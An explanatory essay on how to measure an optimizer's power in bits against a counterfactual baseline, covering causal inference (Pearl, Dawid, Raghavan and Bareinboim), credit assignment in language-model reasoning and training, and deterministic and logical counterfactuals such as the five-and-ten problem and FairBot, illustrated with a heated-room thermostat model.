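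The score also depends on the programming language. Altair acknowledges that complexity is defined only up to the choice of a universal machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes every length by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a litre of water but could easily exceed the robot's 11 bits.

We could also use complexity to construct the default distribution, as a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested in 2008, by giving more probability to outcomes that shorter programs can produce. A hundred heads in a row would then be fairly likely by default, and so would score far fewer than 100 bits. This works against Altair's proposal, which treats low complexity as a sign of optimization.

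Altair's follow-up, *Draft: Inferring minimizers*, opens with the question of how to apply the idea to a system that changes over time. It distinguishes orderings that have a lowest element from those that don't, and ends before returning to complexity.

### The drive to the airport

In *Meaning and Agency*, Demski argues that we need to draw a boundary even if we are happy to use beliefs. His example comes from *Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 essays. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport.

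Suppose there are ten junctions, and only one of the 59,049 possible routes gets them to the airport in time. If the baseline is a random choice at each junction, the friend scores 15.85 bits. Demski points out that this baseline doesn't match Yudkowsky's beliefs. If we sampled drives from his beliefs, the turns would look random, but every drive would end at the airport, because he believes his friend knows the way. With those probabilities as the baseline, the friend would score 0 bits.

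Yudkowsky's actual beliefs and the baseline can both give each direction a 1 in 3 chance at every junction, but in his actual beliefs the turns always combine into a route to the airport. To construct the baseline, he has to drop the belief that his friend is a competent driver who wants to get him to his flight, and keep the rest of his beliefs.

But the rest of his beliefs contain evidence of the friend's competence. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't have got into the car if he hadn't been confident of reaching the airport, so if he remembers getting in, he can infer that he trusted the driver. He also describes the friend's knowledge of the city as a property of both the friend and the city, so it isn't obvious which side of the boundary it belongs on. If the car has a satnav that reads out every turn, we have to decide whether to forget that too. If we don't, a baseline driver who follows it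 reaches the airport, and the friend scores 0 bits.

Demski says it may be clear how to selectively forget the agent in many cases, but not in general. He suspects that an algorithm for it would need an "agency detector", because we have to draw a boundary around the agent before we can forget it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the background to this problem. Traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment, but real agents are part of the world they act on. *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises a similar puzzle about the Bible. The world would look different without it, but perhaps the credit for that difference should go to the people who wrote it.

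A commenter on *Meaning and Agency* thought Demski was making too much of this. Sometimes we don't have to forget anything. If you climb a hill expecting a forest and find a grid of suburban houses, your expectations from a moment earlier are a suitable baseline. If you want to know how competent a friend is, you can imagine what a typical person would do in the same situation. The commenter thought people can delete a known optimizer from their models of the world in this way and get meaningful results. Demski agreed that people can often do it, but doubted there was a satisfactory mathematical version, especially one that didn't already rely on some way of detecting agents.

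### Is the measure circular?

If an optimizer is anything with high optimization power, and we calculate optimization power by supposing there are no optimizers, the definition is circular. Yudkowsky's wording is open to this objection because he asks how surprised we would be by the outcome if there were no optimization processes.

The circularity disappears if we name the thing we want to measure. We can point to the thermostat on the wall, specify a replacement and calculate a score without first deciding whether the thermostat is an agent. If we remove a brick from the same wall and the room stays at 20°C, the brick scores 0 bits. So the measure needs a boundary, but it doesn't have to come from a theory of agency. Demski similarly calls the measure a sanity check for agents we have already located, not a method of locating them.

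We can't find agents by trying every possible boundary and keeping those with high scores, because a high score only means that the outcome depended on what was inside the boundary, and outcomes depend on many things that aren't agents. The heater's fuse would also score infinity, since the room would cool to 5°C without it, and the asteroid would also pass. The search would be large, with over a million possible groups of parts in a system of only 20, but even unlimited computing power wouldn't make it work.

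Demski proposes a test that avoids the need to forget. Suppose Alice wants to know whether Bob is an agent pursuing a certain goal. She asks what she would choose if she had that goal and learned Bob's choice. If she would always copy him, she "endorses" him as optimizing for it:

Alice's choice, given that Bob chooses a = a

At each junction, if a passenger who wanted to reach the airport learned which turn the driver had chosen, he would choose the same one. The probabilities in this test can be the passenger's honest beliefs, including his belief that the driver is competent.

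The disadvantage is that endorsement gives a yes or no answer instead of a number of bits. Demski hoped to rank agents by asking whose choice Alice would follow if she knew both, but a reader found a case where this ranking is inconsistent. Suppose Alice has to guess a coin flip. Carol and Dan have both seen the coin, but Carol gives the wrong answer one time in four and Dan only one time in a hundred. Eve says "1" if Dan is wrong and "0" otherwise. Alice would follow Dan over Carol, and Carol over Eve, because she can't learn anything about the coin from Eve's answer alone. But she wouldn't always follow Dan over Eve, because when Eve says "1", Alice should guess the opposite of what Dan says.

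Another reader pointed out that if Alice plays chess better than Bob, she won't endorse his moves, although he is obviously trying to win. Demski would judge such cases, including those of children and animals, from the perspective of an observer with less time, memory or data. Alice would then use a weaker player's probabilities, and would have to decide how weak that player should be.

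## Estimating the run that did not happen

Suppose the agreed baseline is that the heater stays off for the whole run. The thermostat ran last night, and the room was at 20°C this morning. To score the thermostat, we need to know how warm the room would have been this morning with the heater off, which we can't observe.

We can never observe both the treated and the untreated outcome of a single case. This is the fundamental problem of causal inference, which statisticians trace to Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). In an example from *Problem of causal inference*, a patient named Joyce would live another four years with the standard treatment but only one year with a new operation. If she has the standard treatment, we see her live for four years and never learn what would have happened with the operation.

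We can still compare groups, as in MacDermott's experiment with the tidying robot. If we turned the heater on or off at random in many similar rooms, we would learn how often such a room stays warm without heating. But last night's room may have been unusual, perhaps because heat from a neighbour's party came through the wall.

Old records are a poor substitute for the random choice. If people turn the heater off only in summer, the records will show that the room is warmest with the heater off. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that gives one treatment to the oldest fifth of its patients and a second treatment to everyone else. In one version of the example, nobody on the first treatment recovers, while 37.5% of patients on the second do. Yet 40% of all patients would recover if everyone got the first treatment, and 30% if everyone got the second.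 The first treatment looks useless only because the clinic gives it to people who wouldn't have recovered on either.

Park and Lee use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what a symptom tells us about a disease, doing covers whether aspirin will cure a headache, and imagining covers whether the aspirin stopped the headache you had. A randomized trial answers questions about doing, but scoring what the thermostat did last night requires answering a question about imagining.

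### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's framework has a three-step procedure for answering such questions, which *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues, 2025) describes as abduction, action and prediction. We infer the background conditions from what happened (abduction), change the controller (action), and recompute the run under the same conditions (prediction).

We can try this on our heated room if we add a disturbance w, such as a draught or some sunshine:

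T(next) = 0.9T + 0.5 + u + w

The thermostat still sets u = 1.5 + 0.4(20 − T). Suppose the thermometer read 20°C at the start, 19°C after one step and 20°C after two.

1. **Abduction.** At the first step the thermostat sent 1.5, so without a disturbance the room would have stayed at 20°C. It fell to 19°C, so w was −1. At the second step the thermostat sent 1.9, which would have brought the room to 19.5°C. It reached 20°C, so w was +0.5.
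2. **Action.** We replace the thermostat's rule with u = 0.
3. **Prediction.** The first step gives 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 − 1 = 17.5°C. The second gives 0.9 × 17.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 16.75°C.

So the thermostat made the room 3.25 degrees warmer on this run. If we had skipped the first step and assumed no disturbances, we would have estimated 17.15°C for the unheated room instead of 16.75°C.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a fully specified causal model determines the answers to all such questions. Getting that model is difficult. Aalaila and colleagues point out that the procedure assumes we know the equations and can measure without noise. If the thermometer can be wrong by half a degree, we can infer only a range of disturbances, and therefore only a range of temperatures for the unheated room. The disturbances also have to be the same with the heater off. If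 the draught came from a window that someone opened because the heater made the room stuffy, we shouldn't include it when estimating the unheated room's temperature.

The instruction to change the controller and keep everything else the same can also be ambiguous. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman imagine a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger one, who carries either a longsword or a flashy, more expensive mace. The weapons are equally good, but losing to the mace makes the new player overrate it and also teaches the player how to use one. Suppose we want to know what this player would have bought with the new skills but the original opinion of the weapons. A model that predicts purchases from opinions gives the longsword, while one that predicts them from skills gives the mace. Both models fit every purchase in the data, because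 opinions and skills always change together.

A heater with a built-in fan would cause the same problem if the fan always ran when the heater did. But an engineer could rewire the fan to run alone, and that experiment would settle the question.

### Two machines that trials can't tell apart

Such experiments cannot settle every disagreement. For example, suppose two machines, A and B, each toss a hidden coin before every run. In A, the run succeeds if the coin lands heads, whether or not the controller is on. In B, the run succeeds if the coin lands heads or the controller is on, but not both.

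| Coin | Controller | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | On | Success | Failure |
| Heads | Off | Success | Success |
| Tails | On | Failure | Success |
| Tails | Off | Failure | Failure |

Both machines succeed half the time whether the controller is on or off, so we could run a million trials and still not know which machine we had.

If the controller was on and the run succeeded, then in A the coin must have landed heads, so the run would also have succeeded without the controller. In B, the coin must have landed tails, so the run would have failed without the controller.

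This makes a large difference to the score. If we use the success rate from trials as the baseline, the run scores 1 bit on either machine, though on A that bit is pure luck. If we use the probability that this particular run would have succeeded without the controller, the run scores 0 bits on A and infinity on B. We can also get any score in between. Suppose a factory makes both machines in identical cases, and a fraction f are type A. A successful run with the controller on then scores −log₂ f, although the success rate in trials is 50% whatever f is.

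Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, explain why experiments can't settle this question. We want to know how a run in which the controller was on would have ended with it off, and no experiment can do both to the same run. They note that extra assumptions can help, such as monotonicity, which in our case means that the controller never turns a success into a failure. That rules out B, where the controller spoils every run in which the coin lands heads. If the success rates are equal and the controller never does harm, it can't do any good either, which leaves A.

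Researchers base this assumption on other knowledge. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives the example of physical activity and diabetes. No trial can measure the probability that physical activity causes diabetes in someone who would otherwise not have had it, but researchers may have good reason to set that probability to zero. The assumption is doubtful for a heat-seeking missile, because the guidance system might chase a flare when a missile flying straight would have hit the aircraft.

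### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks we should be suspicious of all such claims. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), he objects that by definition we can never observe a counterfactual outcome or check our modelling assumptions about it, even though our conclusions may depend on them. He also argues that we don't need counterfactuals to predict the effects of an action. Someone deciding whether to buy a controller only needs to know the success rates with and without it. For this purpose A and B are equivalent, and neither is worth buying.

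I think Dawid is right about the buyer. But optimization power is often meant to measure what a controller achieved on one occasion, and that requires the difference between A and B.

One reply to Dawid is that trials of the whole machine aren't our only evidence. We could open the case and see whether the controller's wires are connected to anything. If we could read the coin before each run, a single trial with heads and the controller on would be enough, because A would succeed and B would fail. So the untestable assumptions concern only what stays hidden, and we can often leave less hidden by recording more, such as the wind at a missile's launch. For our heated room, the physics of heat is so well tested that few people would reject the figure of 16.75°C because nobody saw it. This reply is weaker for a battlefield or a stock market, where much more stays hidden and the theory is worse.

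### Counterfactuals that experiments can reach

Another reply is that Dawid's claim is too broad. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) prove in *Counterfactual Realizability* that experimenters can physically sample some counterfactual distributions, and give an algorithm that determines which ones.

They assume that a unit can undergo each causal mechanism at most once. A unit might be one patient, one round on a slot machine or, in our case, one night in the heated room. If a patient has taken a drug, we can't go back and withhold it. Even with an antidote, the patient may have developed a tolerance, so a repeat would in effect test a different patient. Holland's problem follows from this assumption, so it doesn't need to be a separate axiom.

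But we can sometimes record what a decision-maker intends to do and then do something else. An earlier version of the work, Raghavan and Bareinboim's *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, simulates a drug court that assigns offenders to counselling or peer support. The judge's choices succeed for 75% of high-risk offenders but only 25% of low-risk ones, or 35% overall. In a randomized trial, each treatment succeeds 60% of the time. Following the judge for high-risk offenders and the trial for everyone else raises the success rate to 63%. If the court records the judge's choice for each offender and then assigns the treatment at random, it finds that following the judge for high-risk offenders and doing the opposite for low-risk ones would succeed 75% of the time.

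We could do the same with a thermostat by logging the command it was about to send and sending a random one instead. We would learn how cold rooms get without heating on nights when the thermostat would have set it to full power. That is closer to what we need than an ordinary trial, because the logged command is evidence of how cold the night was. However, we still wouldn't see how those same nights would have ended if the logged command had been sent.

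Let X be the action the controller chose, Y the outcome of that action, and Yₓ the outcome if we set the action to x instead. Experimenters can sample Yₓ and X together, but not all three. To score a run we already know succeeded, we need the joint distribution of all three.

Raghavan and Bareinboim's general test is to trace the causes of every outcome we ask about. If the same variable appears under two different settings in the same unit, no experiment can sample the combination. Suppose a thermostat's signal reaches a heater and a fan by separate wires. We can send "on" down one wire and "off" down the other, and see how each device responds on the same night. If both signals passed through one relay, it would have to be on and off at once.

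They apply the version with separate wires to a college that uses one model for admissions and another for financial aid. The college can send both models the same CV under names that suggest different races. In 1,000 simulations, classifiers trained with measures from ordinary experiments discriminated significantly about half the time, while those trained with this counterfactual measure nearly always met the fairness requirement.

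### What we can say about a single success

We can't sample some quantities even in principle, including the probability that a successful run would also have succeeded without its controller. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) prove in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* that we can't calculate such a quantity exactly from data we can sample, even if we combine many experiments, unless we assume more about how the mechanisms work.

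We can put bounds on the probability that a success would have happened without the controller. Let p be the success rate with the controller on and q the rate with it off, for the same kind of case. The probability is at least (q + p − 1) ÷ p, or zero if that is negative, and at most q ÷ p, or 1 if that is greater than 1.

| Success rate with controller | Success rate without | Chance that a success would have happened anyway | Score for that run | Score from the trial rate |
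|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 to 100% | 0 bits to infinity | 1 bit |
| 95% | 5% | 0 to 5.3% | At least 4.25 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 95% | 90% | 89.5% to 94.7% | 0.08 to 0.16 bits | 0.15 bits |

In the first row, which covers machines A and B, the bounds rule nothing out. In the second row, 5 runs in 100 would succeed without the controller, so at most 5 of the 95 successes with it would have happened anyway. We can therefore be confident that this controller deserves at least 4.25 bits for a success, but we can't rule out an infinite score. In the third row, 90 runs in 100 would succeed without the controller, and at most 5 of those can fail with it. At least 85 of the 95 successes would therefore have happened anyway, which leaves little doubt about the score. If the controller never turns a success into a failure, the chance that a success would have happened anyway is exactly q ÷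 p.

Recording the intended action can tighten the bounds. In a simulated addiction programme, ordinary data put the average benefit of counselling between −1.3 and 1.6, so it wasn't clear whether to offer it. Raghavan and Bareinboim also used data on whether each participant would normally have received counselling. The average benefit was then between 5.7 and 11.6 for people who wouldn't have received it, and between −2.5 and −0.1 for those who would.

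### Errors that grow

Our heated room forgives mistakes. It keeps only 0.9 of any deviation at each step, so if we get its starting temperature wrong by one degree, the error in our estimate of the unheated room falls to 0.35 degrees after ten steps. In a chaotic system, small errors grow instead. Suppose an error of one millionth grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) each day:

error after t days = 0.000001 × eᵗ

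The error reaches size 1 after 13.8 days, since 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million. If 1 is the difference between two days picked at random, then after two weeks our knowledge of the starting state no longer helps us predict the run. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would extend the prediction by only 6.9 days.

Aalaila and colleagues tested Pearl's steps on simulated chaotic systems whose equations they knew. They added noise to the observations, estimated the hidden states, and compared the predicted counterfactual run with the true one. They repeated this with exact parameters, slightly wrong ones, and ones estimated from the data. Their estimates of the actual run could stay accurate while the counterfactual predictions became severely unreliable. This makes sense because each new observation of the actual run corrects the estimate, but no observations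 of the counterfactual run exist. A model that tracks the real flight well may therefore be useless for predicting where the missile would otherwise have gone.

A controller can make the run that did not happen even harder to estimate. An autopilot that keeps correcting an aircraft's course also removes the effects of small errors, so the actual flight is easy to predict. Without the autopilot, the same errors might grow, so only the flight we can't observe would be chaotic.

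We can still use a distribution over runs. We could simulate 1,000 uncontrolled runs from starting states that differ by less than our measurement error. If 20 of them end at least as well as the actual run, the baseline probability is 1 in 50 and the controller scores 5.6 bits. This gives a finite score without the random commands we had to add for the thermostat. At first the score depends on the precision of our instruments, because better measurements narrow the range of starting states. In many chaotic systems this dependence fades once the runs have spread out and the share that end well has stabilized.

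### Rerunning software

Holland's problem is much less serious for a program that we can copy and reset. We can save its complete state, including that of its random number generator, run it with the controller, then restore the saved state and run it without the controller. If A and B were programs, two runs with the same coin toss would tell them apart. The assumption that a unit undergoes each mechanism at most once doesn't hold for a saved program.

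A random seed fixes a sequence of numbers. If the altered program uses one extra number early on, every later choice gets a different number from before, so the two runs differ in luck as well as in the controller.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) presents a way to infer the random numbers behind a language model's text when nobody saved them. It treats the model as choosing each word by adding a random amount to every candidate word's score and taking the highest total. The method infers random amounts that could have produced the actual text, changes the model, and generates new text with the same amounts, following Pearl's three steps. In the experiments, common techniques for intervening on a model had considerable side effects on its text.

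Here too, a program can use random numbers in different ways that give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Suppose a program chooses between two equally likely words by taking the first on its list if a random number is below one half, and the second otherwise. If we edit the model and the list keeps its order, the program repeats its choice, as machine A does. If the edit reverses the list, the program switches to the other word, as machine B does. With the original program and seed we can find out what would have happened, but the answer may depend on a programming detail that doesn't affect the model's average performance.

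Researchers also use altered runs to assign credit within a single run. In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) took language models' worked solutions to school maths problems, replaced one piece of reasoning at a time with filler, and measured how much less likely the model became to give its final answer. Of 13,737 pieces from 1,467 solutions, they classed 10.9% as critical and another 3.5% as harmful, because replacing those made the answer more likely. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the critical pieces as among those of low importance.

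They then trained three small models with more weight on the important pieces. Accuracy was 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points higher than with equal weights, but at the end of training the difference was statistically significant for only one model. Reversing the weights reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 1.8 points, which suggests that the measurements reflect real differences in importance.

Hiding a piece of text only approximates a rerun, because the text after it stays the same. If a model works out that 23 + 45 = 68 and then doubles 68, hiding the sum leaves the 68 in the next line, so the sum may look unimportant. If the model had to continue from the gap, it might redo the sum or make a mistake. The estimate could therefore be too low or too high.

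Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, did check their estimates against reruns. They asked how a trained model would have behaved if one stage of its training had never happened. Their method estimates this by following the effect of the missing updates through the later training steps, without retraining. They then retrained the models with the stage skipped and compared the results on test examples. For models that recognize handwritten digits, the average correlation between estimate and rerun was 0.95. Harder tasks gave more varied results:

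| Task | Skipping stage 1 | Skipping stage 2 | Skipping stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that grows exponentially with the number of training steps left, much as the error in our chaotic example grows with the number of days. The results for faces fit this pattern, with the worst estimate for the earliest stage, but for X-rays the worst estimate is for the last stage. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size, because estimates that were always double the true effects would still have a correlation of 1 with them.

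These reruns were possible because the later training data didn't depend on the stage that Zhang and colleagues skipped. When a learner collects its own data, an early change also affects what it sees later. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes between feeding the altered learner the original data and letting it collect new data. In one of Rege's examples, the same piece of experience appears helpful under one method and harmful under the other. Rege also proves that knowing how the altered learner would respond to every possible fixed dataset isn't generally enough to predict what would happen if it collected its own, because we also need to know how likely it would be to collect each dataset.

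A faithful rerun has to reset the environment as well as the controller. We can do this for a program that plays chess against another program. An AI agent that has spent a week emailing customers is harder to rerun, because we can restore the agent but the customers have already read the emails. We would have to use simulated customers, and the result would depend on how well we modelled the real ones.

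## Supposing a different action in a deterministic world

To estimate how cold the room would have been without heating, we replaced the thermostat's rule with u = 0. Pearl's procedure allows this, but it doesn't explain how the actual thermostat could have sent a different command. At the second step, the thermostat read 19°C and sent 1.9, as its rule requires.

Suppose the world is deterministic, so that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. Then the state of the world a century ago settled that the thermostat would send 1.9 last night. For it to have sent 0, either the past must have been different or something must have broken a law of nature.

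Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, turns this puzzle into an argument. Applied to the thermostat, it has three premises about what would have been the case if the command had been 0:

- **Past:** the complete state of the world in the distant past would have been the same.
- **Laws:** the actual laws of nature would still have been true.
- **Closure:** anything that follows from what would have been true would also have been true.

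Together they imply that the thermostat would still have sent 1.9, so it would have sent both 0 and 1.9. Something must be wrong, because we can easily work out what would happen in simple deterministic worlds, such as whether a bell would ring if we knocked over some dominoes. Dorr finds Closure very hard to give up, which leaves Past and Laws as the candidates for rejection.

### Keeping the past and breaking a law

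Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, gives up Laws. His example is a deterministic world in which President Nixon never presses the button that would start a nuclear war. We want to know what would have happened if he had pressed it, and Lewis compares four kinds of world in which he does:

- History is exactly the same until shortly before the press. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, against the laws, and war follows.
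- Nothing breaks a law, but the past differs all the way back.
- After the press, a second small miracle stops the signal in the wire. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprint stays on the button.
- After the press, an enormous miracle removes every trace of it, including Nixon's memory and the light that left the window.

We normally mean the first kind. Lewis gets this result by ranking what matters when we compare worlds. Avoiding large, widespread miracles matters most, followed by matching as much of actual history as possible exactly, and then avoiding small miracles. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, so the absence of a war doesn't make the third kind closer to the actual world.

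Elga's *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* argues that in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes, this ranking fails to make the future, but not the past, depend on the present. We can measure a controller without the ranking, because Lewis also gives a simpler recipe for suppositions about a particular time. We keep the past exactly as it was until a short transition period, change no more than we must, and let the actual laws take over. The transition avoids absurd jumps. For example, a match that was a foot from the box needs time to reach it before anyone can strike it.

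Suppose a relay in our room sticks just before the second command. The room is still at 19°C and the disturbance of +0.5 still arrives, so the temperature becomes 0.9 × 19 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 18.1°C. The actual temperature was 20°C, so the command made the room 1.9 degrees warmer.

But the recipe doesn't specify which component the miracle should affect. A relay could stick for one step, a fuse could blow, or an error in the thermostat's memory could lower its target from 20 to 15.25°C. All three are tiny changes that make the second command 0. With no further disturbances, the room then returns to 20°C after the stuck relay, settles at 16.2°C with the wrong target, and falls to 5°C with the blown fuse. We therefore have to choose one of these changes before we can say how the night would have ended.

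The timing of the supposed change matters too. Suppose we ask what the temperature would have been after ten steps if the heater had failed at some point. Lewis's ranking favours a failure at the last step, because that preserves the most history. This means choosing stepwise inaction over inaction since the start, but it's hard to see why preserving history should decide between those two baselines.

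### Keeping the laws and changing the past

Dorr prefers to give up Past. Lewis rejected this option because two deterministic worlds that obey the same laws and differ now must always have differed, and he expected small differences to grow into large ones. A world in which Nixon presses the button might then have an unrecognisable history.

Dorr replies that the growth of small differences helps. In our best deterministic theories, a world that starts close enough to ours stays as close as we like for as long as we like. But small differences eventually grow, so worlds that closely matched ours until last night can differ widely soon afterwards. In some of them, a roulette ball lands on another number or a different set of neurons fires. The past would have differed only in microscopic ways that nobody would have noticed.

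Our model of the room has no microscopic details to vary, so supposing a different command means changing the past on a larger scale. The thermostat sends 0 only if it reads at least 23.75°C. For the room to have been that warm without breaking a law, the first disturbance must have been +3.75 instead of −1. The room would then have ended at 22.4°C, so by this comparison the heat from the second command made the room 2.4 degrees colder. The comparison is wrong because it changes the draught the thermostat was responding to as well as its response.

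If a few atoms in a real thermostat had moved differently, a relay might have stuck while the room was still at 19°C, and the result would again be 18.1°C. So Lewis and Dorr agree about the thermostat as long as only microscopic parts of the past can vary.

Dorr admits that this isn't always enough. For a large comet to have hit Washington yesterday, its path would have to have been different for weeks or years, and astronomers would probably have seen it coming. Dorr suggests that we could hold fixed the approximate history of the Earth, including what the astronomers saw, and change only the comet's history. Similarly, if our building had never had a heater, the builders might have put in thicker walls, so we have to decide whether to hold the actual walls fixed.

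Dorr's main argument for keeping the laws fixed concerns people who care whether the laws are true. Suppose Frank has spent his career defending L, a true deterministic law. If we keep the past fixed instead, putting a glass of water on his lectern would have required an exception to L, so his life's work would have been wrong. It seems absurd that a glass of water could have this effect.

The same problem can affect a score. Suppose a program can print either "L is true" or "L is false", and it prints the first. We rank correct answers above incorrect ones and use a random choice between the two outputs as the baseline. If we keep the laws, only one answer is correct, so the program scores 1 bit. If we keep the past, the program could have printed "L is false" only if something had broken L, and then that answer would also have been correct, so the program scores 0 bits. Dorr's account is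 clearly better here, but the problem doesn't arise for a score based on the temperature of a room, which doesn't depend on whether L has an exception.

### A program that could only give one answer

Supposing a different action is harder when the controller is a deterministic program, because the program's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. If it returns 1.9 for an input of 19, neither a different past nor a broken law of nature would change that. A faulty chip might send 0 to the heater, but then it would not have run the program correctly. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes an agent that considers an alternative as asking what would happen if f(x) were c, when in fact f(x) is b.

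Ordinary logic doesn't help, because everything follows from a contradiction. Probability doesn't help either. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, so if we are certain that the program won't take the action, we have to divide zero by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go wrong with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the code of its very simple universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements of this form:

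"If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y."

It takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the 10. This looks safe because the 10 is worth more. But let P be the statement "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the agent can find.
2. The agent then takes the 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
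3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the 10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this by reasoning through steps 1 to 4.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if we can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then we can prove P. So P has a proof, and if the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

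The agent has made no logical error. Its statement "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true in the logical sense, but it's useless as a guide to what the agent would have received by taking the 10. If we used that statement as the baseline for our measurement, we would conclude that the agent's choice gained $5, when it actually lost $5.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. The agent could act on the shortest proof about the payoffs. This works in the simple universe, but if we make the universe's code harder to analyse without changing what it does, the shortest proof may be a misleading one like P. The agent could also allow for hardware faults, so that no action is impossible. But if it would turn right only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it might expect turning right to be disastrous simply because it would be malfunctioning.

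Another fix is to make the agent occasionally act at random, in a way it can't predict, so that it learns what each action leads to. This usually helps, but an unpredictable action can have different consequences from a habitual one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but the agent wouldn't get the job if it had a policy of stealing.

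### Attempts at logical counterfactuals

A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if a mathematical fact, such as a program's output, had been different. Wilson (2021), in *Counterpossible Reasoning in Physics*, gives some reason to think we can reason usefully from impossible suppositions. Physicists work out what false theories predict, and if the actual laws are the only possible ones, as some philosophers believe, those theories are impossible. Wilson suggests that physicists pretend such a theory describes a real possibility. We could similarly pretend that a program returned 0, but we would still have to decide what else changes in the pretence. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raises the questions of which laws of logic would fail and how this would affect other programs, and expresses doubt that these questions have meaningful answers.

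Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, offer a partial method. They represent a program's output as a variable in a model of the world, set the variable to another value, and recompute everything that depends on it. This is Pearl's method applied to a mathematical fact instead of a physical event. It gives definite answers if we already know what depends on the output. They have no general way to find this out, and they say that finding one may be the largest open problem for their theory. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* also describes the whole problem as working out which processes depend on which others.

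The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions the need for an impossible supposition. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes the other action. This involves no contradiction, because agents of that kind could exist. It seems to work well for the five-and-ten problem, since an agent of the kind that takes the 10 gets $10. But we still have to decide whether copies and predictions of the agent would change with it.

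In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) avoid impossible suppositions by having agents predict their own actions along with everything else. An agent that is unsure what it will do can treat each possible action as evidence about what similar agents will do. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such agents settle into a stable pattern in which each responds optimally given its beliefs. This can let agents cooperate when they would otherwise work against each other.

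For measurement, though, evidence can be misleading. If we learn that our thermostat sent 0, we should infer that the room was warm, which is how we got the absurd figure of 22.4°C.

Researchers have made more progress on predicting what programs will actually do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which also led the other agent to take the $5. Others have since formalized this kind of reasoning in the proof-checking language Lean. Levine also describes logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. But predicting that a program will return 1.9 doesn't tell us what would have happened if it had returned 0.

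In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski optimistically listed research directions with a good chance of "basically solving" the problem, but the formal results were still unwritten. In September 2026, Levine still listed as open the more basic question of how long a proof Löb's theorem may require. Without an answer, we can't say in general how long two FairBots have to search before they cooperate.

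### Two rooms and one program

We can ask what would have happened if a thermostat that runs a program had been replaced with another device, or what would have happened if its program had given a different output. These questions can have different answers when the program runs in more than one place.

Suppose two adjacent rooms, separated by a perfectly insulated wall, each have a heater and a thermostat. Both thermostats run copies of the same program, both rooms start at 20°C, and there are no disturbances. If we replace the thermostat in the first room with a device that always sends 0, that room falls to 5°C and the other stays at 20°C. If we instead suppose that the program always returned 0, both rooms fall to 5°C, because both thermostats run it.

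Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this kind of dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work out 6288 + 1048, their answers depend on the same mathematical fact, although neither calculator affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, so imagining one green shouldn't change the other's color. Dorr accepts a similar result for a perfectly symmetrical universe with simple laws, where everyone has a mirror-image counterpart. In that universe, if you had raised your arm, your counterpart would have raised one too, without either of you causing the other to do it.

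The difference also affects the score in bits. Suppose an outcome is good enough only if both rooms are within half a degree of 20°C, and the baseline is one random command between 0 and 3, kept for the whole run. As before, a random command has a 1 in 30 chance of working.

| What we change | Heating lost if the new command is 0 | Score against random commands |
|---|---|---|
| The first room's thermostat | 15 degrees in one room | 4.9 bits |
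| Both thermostats, separately | 15 degrees in each room | 9.8 bits |
| The program's answer | 15 degrees in each room | 4.9 bits |

Two separate devices would both have to give a lucky command, which has a 1 in 900 chance. If the program gave a random answer, both rooms would receive it, so one lucky command would be enough. The program accounts for twice as much heat as one thermostat but gets the same score in bits.

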